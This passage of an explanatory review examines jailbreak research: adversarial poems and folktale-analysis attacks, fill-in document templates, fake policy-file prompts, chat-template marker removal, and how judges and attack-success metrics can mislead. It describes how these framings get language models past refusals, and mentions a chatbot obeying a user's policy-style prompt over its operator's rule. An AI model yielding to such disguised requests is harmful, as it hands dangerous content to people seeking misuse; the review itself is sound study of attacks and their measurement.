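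Researchers also disagree about whether attention explains a model's behaviour at all. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that very different patterns of attention could lead to the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that whether attention is an explanation depends on how one defines explanation, and that the alternative patterns do poorly on a simple diagnostic test. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, concluded that attention is a noisy guide to which parts of the input matter. All three papers are about much older models.

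Icaro Lab knew of this dispute when it planned the research. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, warn that attention patterns can mislead. They chose to start with the model's components partly because looking for concepts in its internal states would have needed more computing power. A stronger test would be to change the model's internal activity and see whether its answers change. Sorokoletova and colleagues propose looking for a "poetic processing mode" inside the model and weakening it, but leave this to later work.

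### A large gap in one set and almost none in another

The ablations and probes are meant to explain why Qwen3-14B gives more unsafe answers to poems than to prose. In the main set, its attack success rate (ASR) was 10.44% for prose and 46.92% for verse. The gap was much smaller in the 20 hand-labelled pairs, where six prose requests (30%) and seven poems (35%) drew unsafe answers. The researchers used those pairs to calibrate their attention measurements, not to measure the effect of verse, but the small gap still needs explaining.

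Chance could explain the result for the poems. If the true rate of unsafe answers to verse were 46.92%, seven or fewer out of 20 would occur about 20% of the time. Chance is a much weaker explanation for the prose result, because at a true rate of 10.44%, six or more unsafe answers out of 20 would occur only about 1.4% of the time. So the main puzzle is why the model gave so many unsafe answers to the prose requests.

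One possible reason is that the 20 pairs cover only the four subjects of the lab's original hand-written poems, while the main set is much broader. If the proportions are also the same as in those poems, six pairs are about cyberattacks and three about loss of control. Qwen3-14B may refuse such requests less often than requests about violence or abuse.

The wording of the prose could also explain the small gap in the 20 pairs. In the main set, the prose came first, but for these pairs the researchers may have started with the poems and stripped them down to prose. That prose could lack explicit words just as the poems do. The two versions would then differ in verse but hardly in vocabulary, so the vocabulary explanation would predict a small gap. This is speculation, because the pairs are not public.

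Another possible explanation for the gap is that the poems in the main set ask for more than the prose does, because the rewriting instruction demanded a request for practical help. Bisconti and colleagues say their instruction ruled out any enrichment of the harm, but the one Sorokoletova and colleagues published contains no such rule. If the poem and the prose in each of the 20 pairs ask for equally specific help, specificity would not contribute to the gap in those pairs.

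The labels are a less likely cause, since people checked those in the main set too.

The low rate of unsafe answers to the 20 poems may also depend on the model. The larger Qwen3-32B gave unsafe answers to 70% of the lab's original hand-written poems, twice Qwen3-14B's rate on the 20 poems in this set. If the two sets contain the same poems, the smaller model may have misunderstood some of them instead of refusing.

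## Documents to fill in and stories to analyse

People often ask a language model to do an ordinary job on a document, such as completing a form or summarising a report. Someone can make a harmful request the same way, with a prompt that contains a form with blanks, a settings file or a short story. The model then produces the harmful content by doing the job. These prompts change the task itself, whereas a poem mainly changes how the request is written.

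### Forms with blanks

In the restaurant example, the customer might send an unfinished inspection report with a blank section on how the kitchen makes the soup. This is a document template, but research on jailbreaks often uses "template" differently. *Beyond Fixed and Dynamic Prompts* (2025) defines a jailbreak template as a reusable text into which an attacker can insert any harmful request. A role-play script would qualify, even though it has no blanks for the model to fill.

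Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Trojan Example*, tested a document template in the first sense. The template resembles a safety review in which the model has to supply an example of a harmful text and a critique of it. The researchers also disguised the harmful words, for instance by encoding them, and had another language model rewrite the request after each failure. They used the 100 requests in JBB-Behaviors, a public set that covers ten kinds of harm. A judge model scored the answers from 1 to 10. Only a 10 counted as a success, and people checked the successes.

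The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for the full method and for each half of it alone.

| Model | Document, words disguised | Document, plain words | Words disguised, no document |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 47% | 5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94% | 77% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 88% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 57% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100% | 38% | 7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 95% | 44% | 9% |
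| Llama 3 8B | 77% | 5% | 58% |

On six of the seven models, the document weakened refusal much more than the disguised words did. These models often produced the harmful text even when the document named the harm openly. Llama 3 8B did the opposite, which Liu and colleagues attribute to its sensitivity to openly harmful words. The document and the disguised words also reinforced each other. On DeepSeek-V3.1, the document alone reached 38%, the disguised words alone 7%, and the two together 100%.

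The experiment has no plain-chat condition, so it can't show how much the document adds to an ordinary request. Repeated attempts also make the figures harder to interpret, and Liu and colleagues give the limit as ten attempts in one place and five in another. The full method doesn't depend on repetition, because a single attempt succeeded more than 70% of the time on most models. The lower figures may depend more on the number of attempts. If the plain-words condition also allowed ten, a success rate of about 6% per attempt would be enough to produce GPT-4o's 47%.

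Liu and colleagues argue that the safety critique hides the harmful purpose of the task. When they removed the request for a critique, the average ASR fell from 93% to 73%. A cruder measure, which counts any answer without the usual phrases of refusal, fell only from 98% to 89%. About half of the loss therefore seems to come from answers that didn't refuse but weren't detailed enough to score a 10. Liu and colleagues also observe that models write longer and more detailed examples when asked for a critique. The critique may therefore raise the ASR as much by improving the answers as by preventing refusals.

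### Requests that look like policy files

Software often keeps its rules and settings in a structured file, in a format such as XML or JSON. In *Novel Universal Bypass for All Major LLMs*, McCauley, Yeung and colleagues (2025) at the security company HiddenLayer describe prompts that imitate such a file and set out what the model may and may not do. They list 21 models as vulnerable, three of them only after small changes to the prompt.

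The list gives a yes for each model but no success rate, so a yes could mean one success after many failures. The post describes no test set and no comparison with plain requests. SecurityWeek repeated the claim along with HiddenLayer's conclusion that models need additional security tools, which HiddenLayer sells.

It is also unclear what the file format contributes. The prompts that worked across models combined it with role play, altered spellings and a ban on refusing. Wei and colleagues had already found that forbidding the usual refusal phrases works without any file. McCauley and colleagues add that the prompt can use any notation the model can read as policy. If so, the important feature may be the text's apparent authority, but they didn't test that separately.

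One of their demonstrations tested a refusal that the operator had required. They told a healthcare chatbot, in its system prompt, never to give medical advice, then used a policy-style prompt to get a treatment plan from it. The chatbot followed a user's text over its operator's rule, which is a security problem. But a treatment plan isn't harmful in the way that help with a weapon is, so the result is little evidence about safety training.

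Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) include HiddenLayer's published prompt among the baselines for their own attacks in *Strong but Brittle*. They criticise methods that mask a request in this way for diluting it, which makes the answers indirect and less harmful. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a tester sent an AI agent a role-play persona and fake XML and JSON configuration tags meant to switch off its safety rules. The agent dismissed the tags as text with no function and refused. This is only one agent, but it shows that such prompts do not always work.

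*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on 264 harmful requests, first plainly and then through eleven known attacks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Attacks in two categories, "role-play and template jailbreaks" and "wrappers and schemas", succeeded most often, but neither category isolates the effect of giving the model a document to complete.

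The effect differed by model size. The three smaller models became less safe by about 21 points, so the overall average implies little average change in the five larger ones. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. Maple and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that a model may refuse because a prompt has the features of a jailbreak, regardless of the content requested. Such a refusal would also be tied to the prompt's surface, but here the surface makes the model more cautious.

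### Adversarial Tales

In January 2026, Icaro Lab followed its work on poems with an attack it calls Adversarial Tales. The attack draws on Vladimir Propp, who studied Russian folktales and found that they share a fixed sequence of events despite their different characters. He called these events functions and identified 31 of them. A wizard may tell the hero where to find a sword in one tale, and a bird may show the hero the way to a well in another. Both are the same function, guidance, because they play the same part in the plot.

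A harmless example shows how the attack uses this scheme. The customer writes a story about a young cook whose inn is failing. An old ferryman explains how to make the famous soup, she cooks it, and the inn fills with guests. The customer then asks the restaurant's assistant to identify the guidance in the story and explain in detail what the cook learned, so a thorough literary analysis would contain the recipe.

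Bisconti and colleagues wrote 40 such stories by hand, with cyberpunk settings, and sent each one in a single message. The stories covered the same four subjects as the lab's hand-written poems. They tested Gemini 3 Pro Preview and the 25 models from the poetry study. They labelled the answers as they had in that study, with people checking a 5% sample.

The average attack success rate was 71.3%, with individual models ranging from 33% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3-Max and Llama 4 Scout. The table compares the tales with the hand-written poems.

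| Models, lighter to larger | ASR, hand-written poems | ASR, tales |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, mini, full | 0%, 5%, 10% | 38%, 35%, 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 | 10%, 45%, 35% | 33%, 56%, 47% |
| Grok 4 Fast, Grok 4 | 45%, 35% | 61%, 44% |
| gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b | 65%, 50% | 77%, 57% |
| Llama 4 Scout, Maverick | 70%, 70% | 94%, 88% |
| Qwen3-32B, Max | 70%, 90% | 88%, 94% |
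| Mistral Small 3.2, Large | 80%, 85% | 82%, 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Flash, Pro | 75%, 90%, 100% | 84%, 90%, 86% |

The GPT-5 models gave unsafe answers to almost none of the poems but to more than a third of the tales. GPT-5 nano's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0% on the poems to 38% on the tales. This would fit the suggestion that small models miss requests hidden in metaphor if the tales are easier to understand than the poems, but the two sets contain different requests.

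The ASR was 95% for manipulation, 90% for cyberattacks, 52% for weapons of mass destruction and 46% for loss of control. Models that refused usually declined the whole analysis or gave a minimal reply, and rarely pointed to the harmful content in the story. Bisconti and colleagues infer that these refusals may come from general caution rather than recognition of the attack.

### Problems with the 71.3%

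The paper is unclear about whether its overall attack success rate of about 71% covers all 40 stories or only the ten most successful. The caption for the table of results by model refers to all 40, but the captions for the tables by subject, developer and model size mention only the ten best-performing prompts, and all of these tables give the same overall rate. If the rate covers only those ten, it overstates how well a typical story works.

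The captions that mention ten prompts are probably wrong, since most of the averages by developer match those calculated from the table of all 40 tales. For OpenAI, for example, both are 50%. But the figures by model don't quite fit 40 tales with one scored answer each. Every ASR would then be a multiple of 2.5%, and 94% isn't one, even after rounding. Some answers may be missing, or the researchers may have run some tales more than once. There are smaller errors too. Claude Haiku 4.5's ASR is 35% in the introduction but 33% in the table, and the safe and unsafe shares for Claude Opus 4.1 add up to only 90%.

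The lack of a baseline matters more. Bisconti and colleagues' first hypothesis is that analysing a tale will produce more unsafe answers than the same request made directly or in ordinary fictional prose. They report no results for either comparison, so the hypothesis is untested.

It is also unclear how much harm the answers added. In the paper's outline of a typical tale, the story already contains harmful technical content, which the model has to identify and elaborate on. An assistant that repeats the full soup recipe from the customer's story has revealed nothing, but if the ferryman mentions only three of the twelve ingredients and the assistant supplies the rest, it has leaked them. Bisconti and colleagues' criteria for an unsafe answer don't distinguish harmful details in the story from those the model added, so the ASR could include both kinds of answer. Comparing each answer with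 its story and counting only correct new details would separate them.

### Plain requests and literary rewrites

*Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark from the same lab, uses AILuminate requests that DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrote in five forms: a tale to analyse by Propp's scheme, a text in bureaucratic language, a fragmented text that needs interpretation, a theological debate and a stream-of-consciousness memoir. Across 31 models, the ASR was about 55% for the rewrites, against a baseline of 3.84% for the original requests. It ranged from 36.83% for the memoirs to 64.68% for the theological debates.

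The ASR on the rewrites still differed by developer among the newer models in this test. It was 9.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 30.2% for GPT-5.4, but 73.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 81.0% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

The results also cast doubt on Bisconti and colleagues' explanation that the original tales had a lower ASR for weapons of mass destruction because models had received more intensive safety training on that subject. In the new benchmark, weapons had the highest ASR of the three risk categories at 57%, and the other two were within three points. The requests in each category differ between the studies, but a general effect of training on weapons should have appeared in both. The earlier gap may instead reflect which stories the lab wrote.

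The labelling may have widened the difference between the plain requests and the rewrites. The judges had instructions to label doubtful answers as unsafe, and they saw only the model's answer, without the prompt. A long interpretation of a theological debate leaves much more room for doubt than a short refusal of a plain request.

Galisai and colleagues describe the gap as a lack of "stylistic robustness", but every rewrite changes the task as well as the style. The model has to translate, interpret or analyse an obscure text and then produce something practical, such as a protocol. A request for a protocol may also be more specific than the original request, as with the poems made from the same benchmark. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that these combined changes get past refusals, but little evidence of which change is responsible.

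### One broad class or a competing task

Bisconti and colleagues present poems and tales as two examples of a broad class of "structurally-grounded jailbreaks". They expect many more, because a request can be recast in countless cultural forms. They link poems mainly to mismatched generalization, since verse is common in pretraining data and rare in safety training. They think tales also involve competing objectives, because the model can treat the task as legitimate literary analysis. But they concede that both causes probably operate in both attacks.

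The best evidence for a common weakness is that the same models tend to fail both tests. Across the 19 models in the table above, the two sets of scores have a correlation of about 0.94. Differences in general safety between models would also produce this pattern, but that seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. Across the nine developers, the ASR for tales has a correlation of 0.86 with the ASR for the machine-written poems, but only 0.42 with the ASR for the same requests in prose. Nine is a small sample, and the low scores of OpenAI and Anthropic strongly influence both figures, but resistance to poems still seems to predict resistance to tales better than refusal of prose requests does.

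However, a shared weakness need not be literary. Liu and colleagues' document contains no verse, plot or metaphor, yet it often got harmful answers from six models even though the harmful words were undisguised. CodeAttack likewise worked better when the model had a function to finish. These results suggest that a routine task can weaken refusal without an unusual style, and that tales are more like forms and unfinished programs than like poems. They don't rule out mismatched generalization, because safety training may contain few refusals of such tasks.

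Separating the two explanations would require at least four versions of each request: a direct question, the same question inside a story, an analysis task on a plain text, and an analysis task on a story. All four would have to reveal equally little of the answer. If the task is the main cause, the analysis task should weaken refusal nearly as much with a plain text as with a story, and putting the direct question inside a story should weaken it little more than asking the question alone. If the literary form is the main cause, the story should weaken refusal even without the analysis task. Neither the tales study nor the later benchmark includes this comparison.

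## Whether only the form changed, and whether the answers are harmful

An attack success rate (ASR) for requests rewritten as poems, code or stories is good evidence about the effect of form only if the rewritten request asks for the same thing as the original and the outputs labelled unsafe would really help someone cause the harm.

### How a rewrite can change the request

Suppose a customer's plain request to the restaurant's assistant is "What goes into the house soup, and how do I cook it?" A language model turns it into a short poem, which might end by asking for something slightly different:

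| What the poem asks | Change to the request | A full answer |
|---|---|---|
| What gives the soup its glow? | Blurred | Good stock and patience |
| Which herb goes in last? | Narrowed | Thyme |
| How many grams of each ingredient, and how hot should the pot be? | Sharpened | A recipe more exact than the customer first wanted |

The assistant has no reason to refuse the blurred request. Under Xu and colleagues' definition, success depends on the original request, so "good stock and patience" is a failed attack and this drift lowers the ASR. If a judge model labels any cooperative answer unsafe, the drift raises the ASR instead. The answer to the narrowed request reveals part of the secret, but not enough to cook the soup, and a yes-or-no label can't record that. The sharpened request can make an unsafe answer more likely because it demands detail. The rewriting instruction for the machine-written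 poems may have had the same effect.

Matched pairs limit how much of a rise in ASR can come from changes in meaning. With *N* pairs, each pair can add at most 1/*N* to the rise, so if the meaning changed in 10% of the pairs, those pairs can account for at most 10 points. In the poetry study, ASR rose 35 points over 1,200 pairs. For changes in meaning to explain the whole rise, at least 420 poems would have to ask for something different, and 420 would be enough only if every one of them turned a safe answer into an unsafe one on all 25 models.

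### Controls for a change of meaning

Back-translation is one way to find the altered pairs. Someone who has not seen the original request reads the poem and writes in plain prose what it asks for. A second reader compares this with the original. The experimenter can also send the back-translation to the model being tested. If the model answers it as readily as it answered the poem, the poem probably asked for something the model would have given anyway. The model that wrote the poem is a poor choice of back-translator, because it may read its own metaphors more easily than others would.

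The machine-written poems were much longer than the prose requests, so a fair comparison also needs prose requests of the same length that still ask for the recipe, perhaps padded with neutral details about the restaurant.

Harmless requests in the same form show whether the model understands the form and whether it refuses requests just because they use it. If the model gives a plain bread recipe when asked in prose but not in verse, a low attack success rate for soup poems isn't evidence of safety. Chen and colleagues included such a control in their work on engineering specifications.

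Maths problems are an unusually strict test of whether a rewrite keeps its meaning, because each has one right answer. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite school maths problems to be about harmful subjects such as bombs, without changing the numbers or logic. GPT-4o then rewrote these versions to be about harmless but odd subjects such as unicorns. The researchers kept a harmful version only if the model they were testing could solve the unicorn version.

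The filter was necessary because the rewriting had probably changed some of the problems. Llama 3.1 405B solved 95.1% of the ordinary school problems but only 52.0% of the unicorn problems, although part of that gap may exist because the strange setting made some problems harder, or because the two sets may not contain exactly the same problems. Turning a request into verse leaves more room for error than this simple rewriting task, which included an explicit instruction to preserve the content. A request in verse also has no numerical answer that can be checked to detect a change in meaning.

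### Three ways to label an answer

The easiest way to label answers is to search them for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and count an attack as successful if none appears. A judge model can instead label each answer, usually with the request included in its input. People can also label answers, but this is slower, and both people and judge models need a definition of harm.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared phrase matching with two automatic judges, using 50 AdvBench requests and three small open models. The table shows the average attack success rate (ASR) for four attacks and for the plain requests.

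| Attack | No refusal phrase | Fine-tuned classifier | Qwen3 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rarely used languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Nested science-fiction story | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| None (plain requests) | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Of the eight attacks in the study, translation scored best on the first measure and worst on the last. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 answers that the classifier's selection step had picked from Vicuna, one of the three models. Of these, 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing it or helping with it.

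The classifier found no successes for the science-fiction story, the attack closest to the literary forms, while Qwen3 found 56 out of 150. Neither judge is consistently stricter than the other. Nguyen and colleagues did not validate either judge against independent human labels, so the table shows that the two disagree but not which one is right.

Phrase matching can be just as misleading for plain requests. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) gave 167 harmful requests to the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B. Only 15.0% of the answers contained a refusal phrase, yet a judge labelled 49.1% as not harmful. The ASR is therefore 85.0% by phrase matching and 50.9% by the judge. They attribute most of the difference to incoherent or repetitive text. They also describe models that refuse in words missing from the phrase list, and models that apologise and then do what the user asked. Phrase matching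 counts the latter answers as refusals, which lowers the ASR.

Grading an answer by its usefulness goes back largely to Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. They had tried to reproduce a reported 43% ASR for requests in Scots Gaelic and got mostly vacuous or incoherent answers. Their judge therefore scores how specific and how convincing an answer is, each from 1 to 5 and then rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

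$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A soup recipe rated 2 for specificity and 4 for being convincing has rescaled scores of 0.25 and 0.75, so it scores 0.5 overall.

Souly and colleagues compared the scores of several automated judges with human scores for 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching scored the answers 0.48 too high on average. Their own judge and the classifier released with HarmBench were each only 0.01 too high.

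*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is much less reassuring about judges. It covers five methods, including plain requests, on four open models. People labelled 6,642 outputs that a version of the StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, they found only 1,437 (22%) harmful, although the percentages printed beside those counts are swapped. Four other judges did little better than chance on a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs.

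The two results conflict less than they seem to. People labelled only flagged outputs, which excluded the plain refusals that any judge gets right. One of the attacks also made up to 10,000 tries per request. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand would produce about ten false alarms in that many tries, so it could be accurate on single answers and still be useless for deciding whether a long search had succeeded.

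The judges on a panel like the one in the poetry study may make the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* provides some evidence for this, reporting that judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

### Judges and the style of an answer

A change in the form of a request often changes the style of the answer, and style alone can affect a judge. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite each of 100 model outputs, half of them harmful, in three styles. New human labels agreed with the old ones at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting hardly changed how harmful the outputs were.

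Bullet points made little difference to the four judges they tested, and a formal news style mattered mainly for one of them. Storytelling had larger effects:

| Judge | Harmful outputs missed, original | Harmful outputs missed, story | Harmless outputs flagged, original | Harmless outputs flagged, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
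| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

Three of the judges became more likely to call an output safe, which would make a literary attack look weaker than it is. Llama Guard became less likely to do so. Each group had only 50 outputs, so each output accounts for two percentage points and only the larger changes mean much.

Harmless text around the harmful part can matter even more. When Eiras and colleagues put a harmless answer before and after each output, WildGuard missed every harmful output, while HarmBench's judge missed no more than before. They added this text to fool the judges, but a long literary analysis with a few dangerous sentences in the middle has a similar structure, even if nobody meant it to fool a judge.

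### How large a gap a judge can create

Suppose a share *α* of a model's answers is truly harmful. The judge flags a share *t* of the harmful answers and, wrongly, a share *f* of the harmless ones. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the ASR will then on average be

$$\text{ASR} = \alpha t + (1 - \alpha) f$$

Suppose 20% of the assistant's answers are harmful and the judge catches 95% of them, whether the requests are in prose or verse. The judge also wrongly flags 2% of the harmless answers to prose but 15% of the harmless answers to poems, perhaps because those answers discuss dark imagery.

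- In prose, the ASR is 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.02 = 20.6%.
- In verse, it is 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.15 = 31.0%.

Verse seems to have raised the ASR by 10.4 points, but the model behaved the same way both times.

These error rates are invented. The rates that Eiras and colleagues measured for the HarmBench judge produce an error in the opposite direction. If 40% of the answers were harmful in both styles, the ASR would be 48.4% for the originals and 34.0% for the stories, so the judge's errors could hide a real rise of 14 points.

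Reporting a judge's overall accuracy does not solve the problem. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each give harmful answers half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured ASR is still 46% for one system and 60% for the other, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on them.

By the same formula, if the true rate for poems had stayed at 8.08% and the judges had caught every harmful answer, they would have had to wrongly flag 38% of the harmless answers to reach 43.07%. None of the four judges in Eiras and colleagues' tests wrongly flagged that large a share in any style. Together with the human check of Qwen3-14B's labels, this makes it unlikely that judge error produced most of the gap, though it could easily have changed the gap by several points.

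### Whether the answers are any good

Even a correct label of "unsafe" may mean only that the model went along with the request. Most researchers cannot safely test whether instructions for a weapon would work, so Nikolić and colleagues turned to subjects with known answers. They trained or instructed models to refuse questions about maths or biology, used eight jailbreaks to get past the refusals, and checked the answers. Their "jailbreak tax" is the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

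$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy after the jailbreak}}{\text{accuracy before}}$$

Accuracy after the jailbreak counts only the questions the model actually answered, so the tax does not include refusals.

Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of the school maths problems. When it was told to refuse maths and then attacked with PAIR, it lost 91% of that accuracy and got only about 8% of its answers right. Filling the prompt with many examples of answered questions reduced its accuracy very little. The size of the loss was not clearly related to how often a jailbreak got an answer, and larger models did not lose less accuracy.

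The losses were smaller with a commercial model's own safety training. Claude 3.5 Haiku originally refused 92.8% of the maths problems about harmful subjects. PAIR and a related method got answers to more than 99% of them, and accuracy fell by at most 26% compared with the unicorn problems.

Souly and colleagues had found a similar pattern with harmless exam questions. They applied various jailbreaks to 171 of these questions and gave them to GPT-4o. The jailbreaks that best prevented refusals on harmful requests tended to lower its score the most. GPT-4o had no reason to refuse these questions, so the lower scores reflect worse answers.

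Changes in meaning may explain part of the tax. PAIR rewrites the request, so a wrong answer to the original problem might be a right answer to an altered one. Nikolić and colleagues therefore also tested a version of PAIR instructed not to change the question itself.

None of the eight attacks used verse, code or a schema, so the 91% doesn't measure how good an answer to a poem would be. But the method would be easy to apply to these forms. A researcher could train a model to refuse maths, ask it for the same sums in rhyme and in unfinished programs, and count the correct answers.

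### Why success rates from different studies cannot be ranked

CodeMimicry's average attack success rate was 96%, compared with 43% for the machine-written poems and 29% for the automated attack based on engineering specifications. These rates can't be used to rank code, verse and specifications, because the tests used different requests, models and criteria for success. CodeMimicry was allowed several attempts and scored by a strict judge, while the poems were allowed one attempt and scored under a lenient definition of success. The specification attack succeeded only if it produced a working malicious program.

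Changing the number of attempts can reverse a ranking even within one study. On Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues first found an ASR of 64% for repeated rewriting and 32% for the science-fiction story. When they allowed five answers to the story instead of one and cut the rewriting from five separate searches to one, the ASR fell to 16% for rewriting and rose to 66% for the story. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a published comparison in which one method scored 89% and another 31%, because the first figure came from the best of 392 answers to each request and the second from a single answer.

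The ASR from repeating a plain request also depends on the labeling method. When Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2 a hundred times each, phrase matching counted all 50 as successes and Qwen3 counted half. One of the researchers read the answers and, using informal criteria, put the figure at about 42%.

Giving every judge the same written definition of harm would not make the results comparable either. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports that judges mostly keep to their own standard of what is unsafe, even when told to apply another policy. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence that an ASR can also change considerably with the system prompt and the chat template (the markers that separate the turns of a conversation). It argues that a single ASR for an attack is incomplete without the spread across the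 attack's variants. The 43% for poems, for example, comes from one rewriting instruction, and another might have given a very different result.

The most trustworthy comparisons therefore use the same requests in two forms, with the same model, number of attempts and judge. A person still needs to check the judge's errors in each form separately.

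## Is refusal tied to the surface of chat requests?

When a model refuses a request in chat and answers it in another form, many researchers conclude that its refusals depend on how requests look. Ren and colleagues explain CodeAttack by the distance of code from natural language, and Bisconti and colleagues hold that style alone gets past safety training. In steps, the argument goes like this:

1. A model refuses a harmful request in plain chat.
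2. It understands the same request in another form.
3. A full answer would do as much harm in either form.
4. The model answers the request in the other form.
5. So its refusals respond to the surface of a request rather than to the harm in it.

In the restaurant example, the assistant refuses to answer the customer's question about the soup, but it understands his poem and responds with the whole recipe. The assistant seems to have declined only questions that sounded like recipe questions, without ever protecting the recipe itself.

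### Checking the premises

Models usually refuse the plain request, but some of the refusals may come from an external filter, as GPT-4o's probably did. A fair version of the argument covers only requests that the model itself refused in chat.

A model can understand what task a reworded request describes without recognising that the task is harmful. A correct and useful answer shows only that the model worked out the task. Failing to recognise harm is a different fault from recognising it and answering anyway.

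The claim that the harm is the same depends on the rewriting preserving the request's meaning, and the claim that the model really answers depends on the responses being labelled correctly. For the machine-written poems, changes in meaning are a bigger concern than judge errors.

### A weak conclusion and a strong one

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion doesn't follow. A matched pair changes the form of a request and keeps the harm the same, so a difference in refusals shows that form matters but leaves open whether harm matters too.

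Let *R*(*h*, *f*) be the share of requests that a model refuses, where *h* is either harmful or harmless and *f* is the form. The weak conclusion is that surface affects refusal:

$$R(\text{harmful}, \text{chat}) > R(\text{harmful}, \text{other form})$$

The strong conclusion is that refusal tracks only surface. In that case, a model should refuse harmful and harmless requests equally often if they look alike:

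$$R(\text{harmful}, f) = R(\text{harmless}, f)$$

An experiment in *Refuse without Refusal* suggests that a model's refusals can depend on more than alarming words. The researchers trained a pretrained Llama 3.1 8B on refusals that open with a stock sentence and then give a reason. The model then complied with 2% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and 39% of the questions in XSTest, which are harmless but contain alarming words, such as "shoot" in a question about photography. A model that reacted only to such words would have complied with both sets at similar rates. But the words probably still had a large effect, because the model failed to help fully with 61% of the harmless questions.

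The balance depended on the training data. When the training answers contained only a reason that named the requested action, compliance rose to 80% on the harmless questions but only to 4% on the harmful ones. The two sets of questions differ in more than harm, so these gaps only roughly measure how much harmfulness affects compliance.

The strong conclusion can still be nearly true of engineering specifications. The models refused very few tasks written this way, harmful or harmless, so their refusals hardly tracked harm at all. Refusals tracked harm fairly well in prose, where the models refused many of the malicious tasks and none of the harmless ones.

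### The chat template

The surface of a chat request includes the markers of the chat template as well as the wording. Developers usually train a model on conversations formatted with this template, so refusal might depend on the markers.

In *ChatBug*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) sent the 520 AdvBench requests to models with the markers changed or missing. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), based on a safety classifier's labels, with both results where the researchers tried two substitute templates.

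| Model | Usual template | No markers | Another model's template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 3.7% | 40.4% | 37.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.9% | 55.6% | 4.6%, 9.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 12.7% | 0.0%, 3.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 1.5%, 0.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 76.9% | 77.7% |

Removing the markers weakened refusal on all five models, but replacing them had little effect on the two Llama models and made Mistral safer. On these three, refusal seems to have depended on the text looking like a conversation of some kind, not on the exact markers. Without markers, a model may partly fall back on continuing text, as it did in pretraining. That would also explain why about half of Vicuna's outputs without markers neither contained a refusal phrase nor counted as harmful.

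The models are old, and people using a chatbot's website can't normally change the template. More importantly, a poem or an unfinished program is still sent inside the usual template, so missing markers can't explain why it gets past refusals.

In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) propose a more general link. They studied six open models with up to 9 billion parameters and focused on the markers between the request and the answer.

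1. They paired harmful requests with harmless ones of the same length and recorded the models' attention just before the answer. On harmful requests, some attention heads shifted their weight from the words of the request to the markers after it.
2. They took a harmful request and replaced the information at those markers with information from a harmless request. This moved the model's internal state strongly towards compliance, even when they changed only a few heads. Replacing the information at the words of the request had much less effect on most models.
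3. They kept the replacement in place while the models wrote their answers. The models then complied with harmful requests about as often as under specialised jailbreaks, and sometimes more often.

Leong and colleagues conclude that models rely too heavily on the template for safety decisions. Their experiments show where those decisions form, but not that the models ignore the request. A model processes text from left to right, so the markers after a request are a natural place for information about it to collect. Replacing that information gives the model a summary of a different, harmless request.

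In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) removed the markers after the request. The share of harmful requests refused, as measured by stock refusal phrases, fell from 100% to 85% on Llama 2, from 96% to 59% on Llama 3 and from 98% to 81% on Qwen2. The markers evidently contribute to refusal, but all three models still refused most harmful requests without them.

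Leong and colleagues found that in Llama 3 8B, the signal for harm at the last markers started low and rose sharply in the middle layers when a jailbreak failed, but rose only a little when one succeeded. A jailbreak may therefore work by keeping information about harm from building up at the point that determines how the model answers. They tested role play, automated rewording and nonsense strings, so whether a poem or a program has this effect is an open question.

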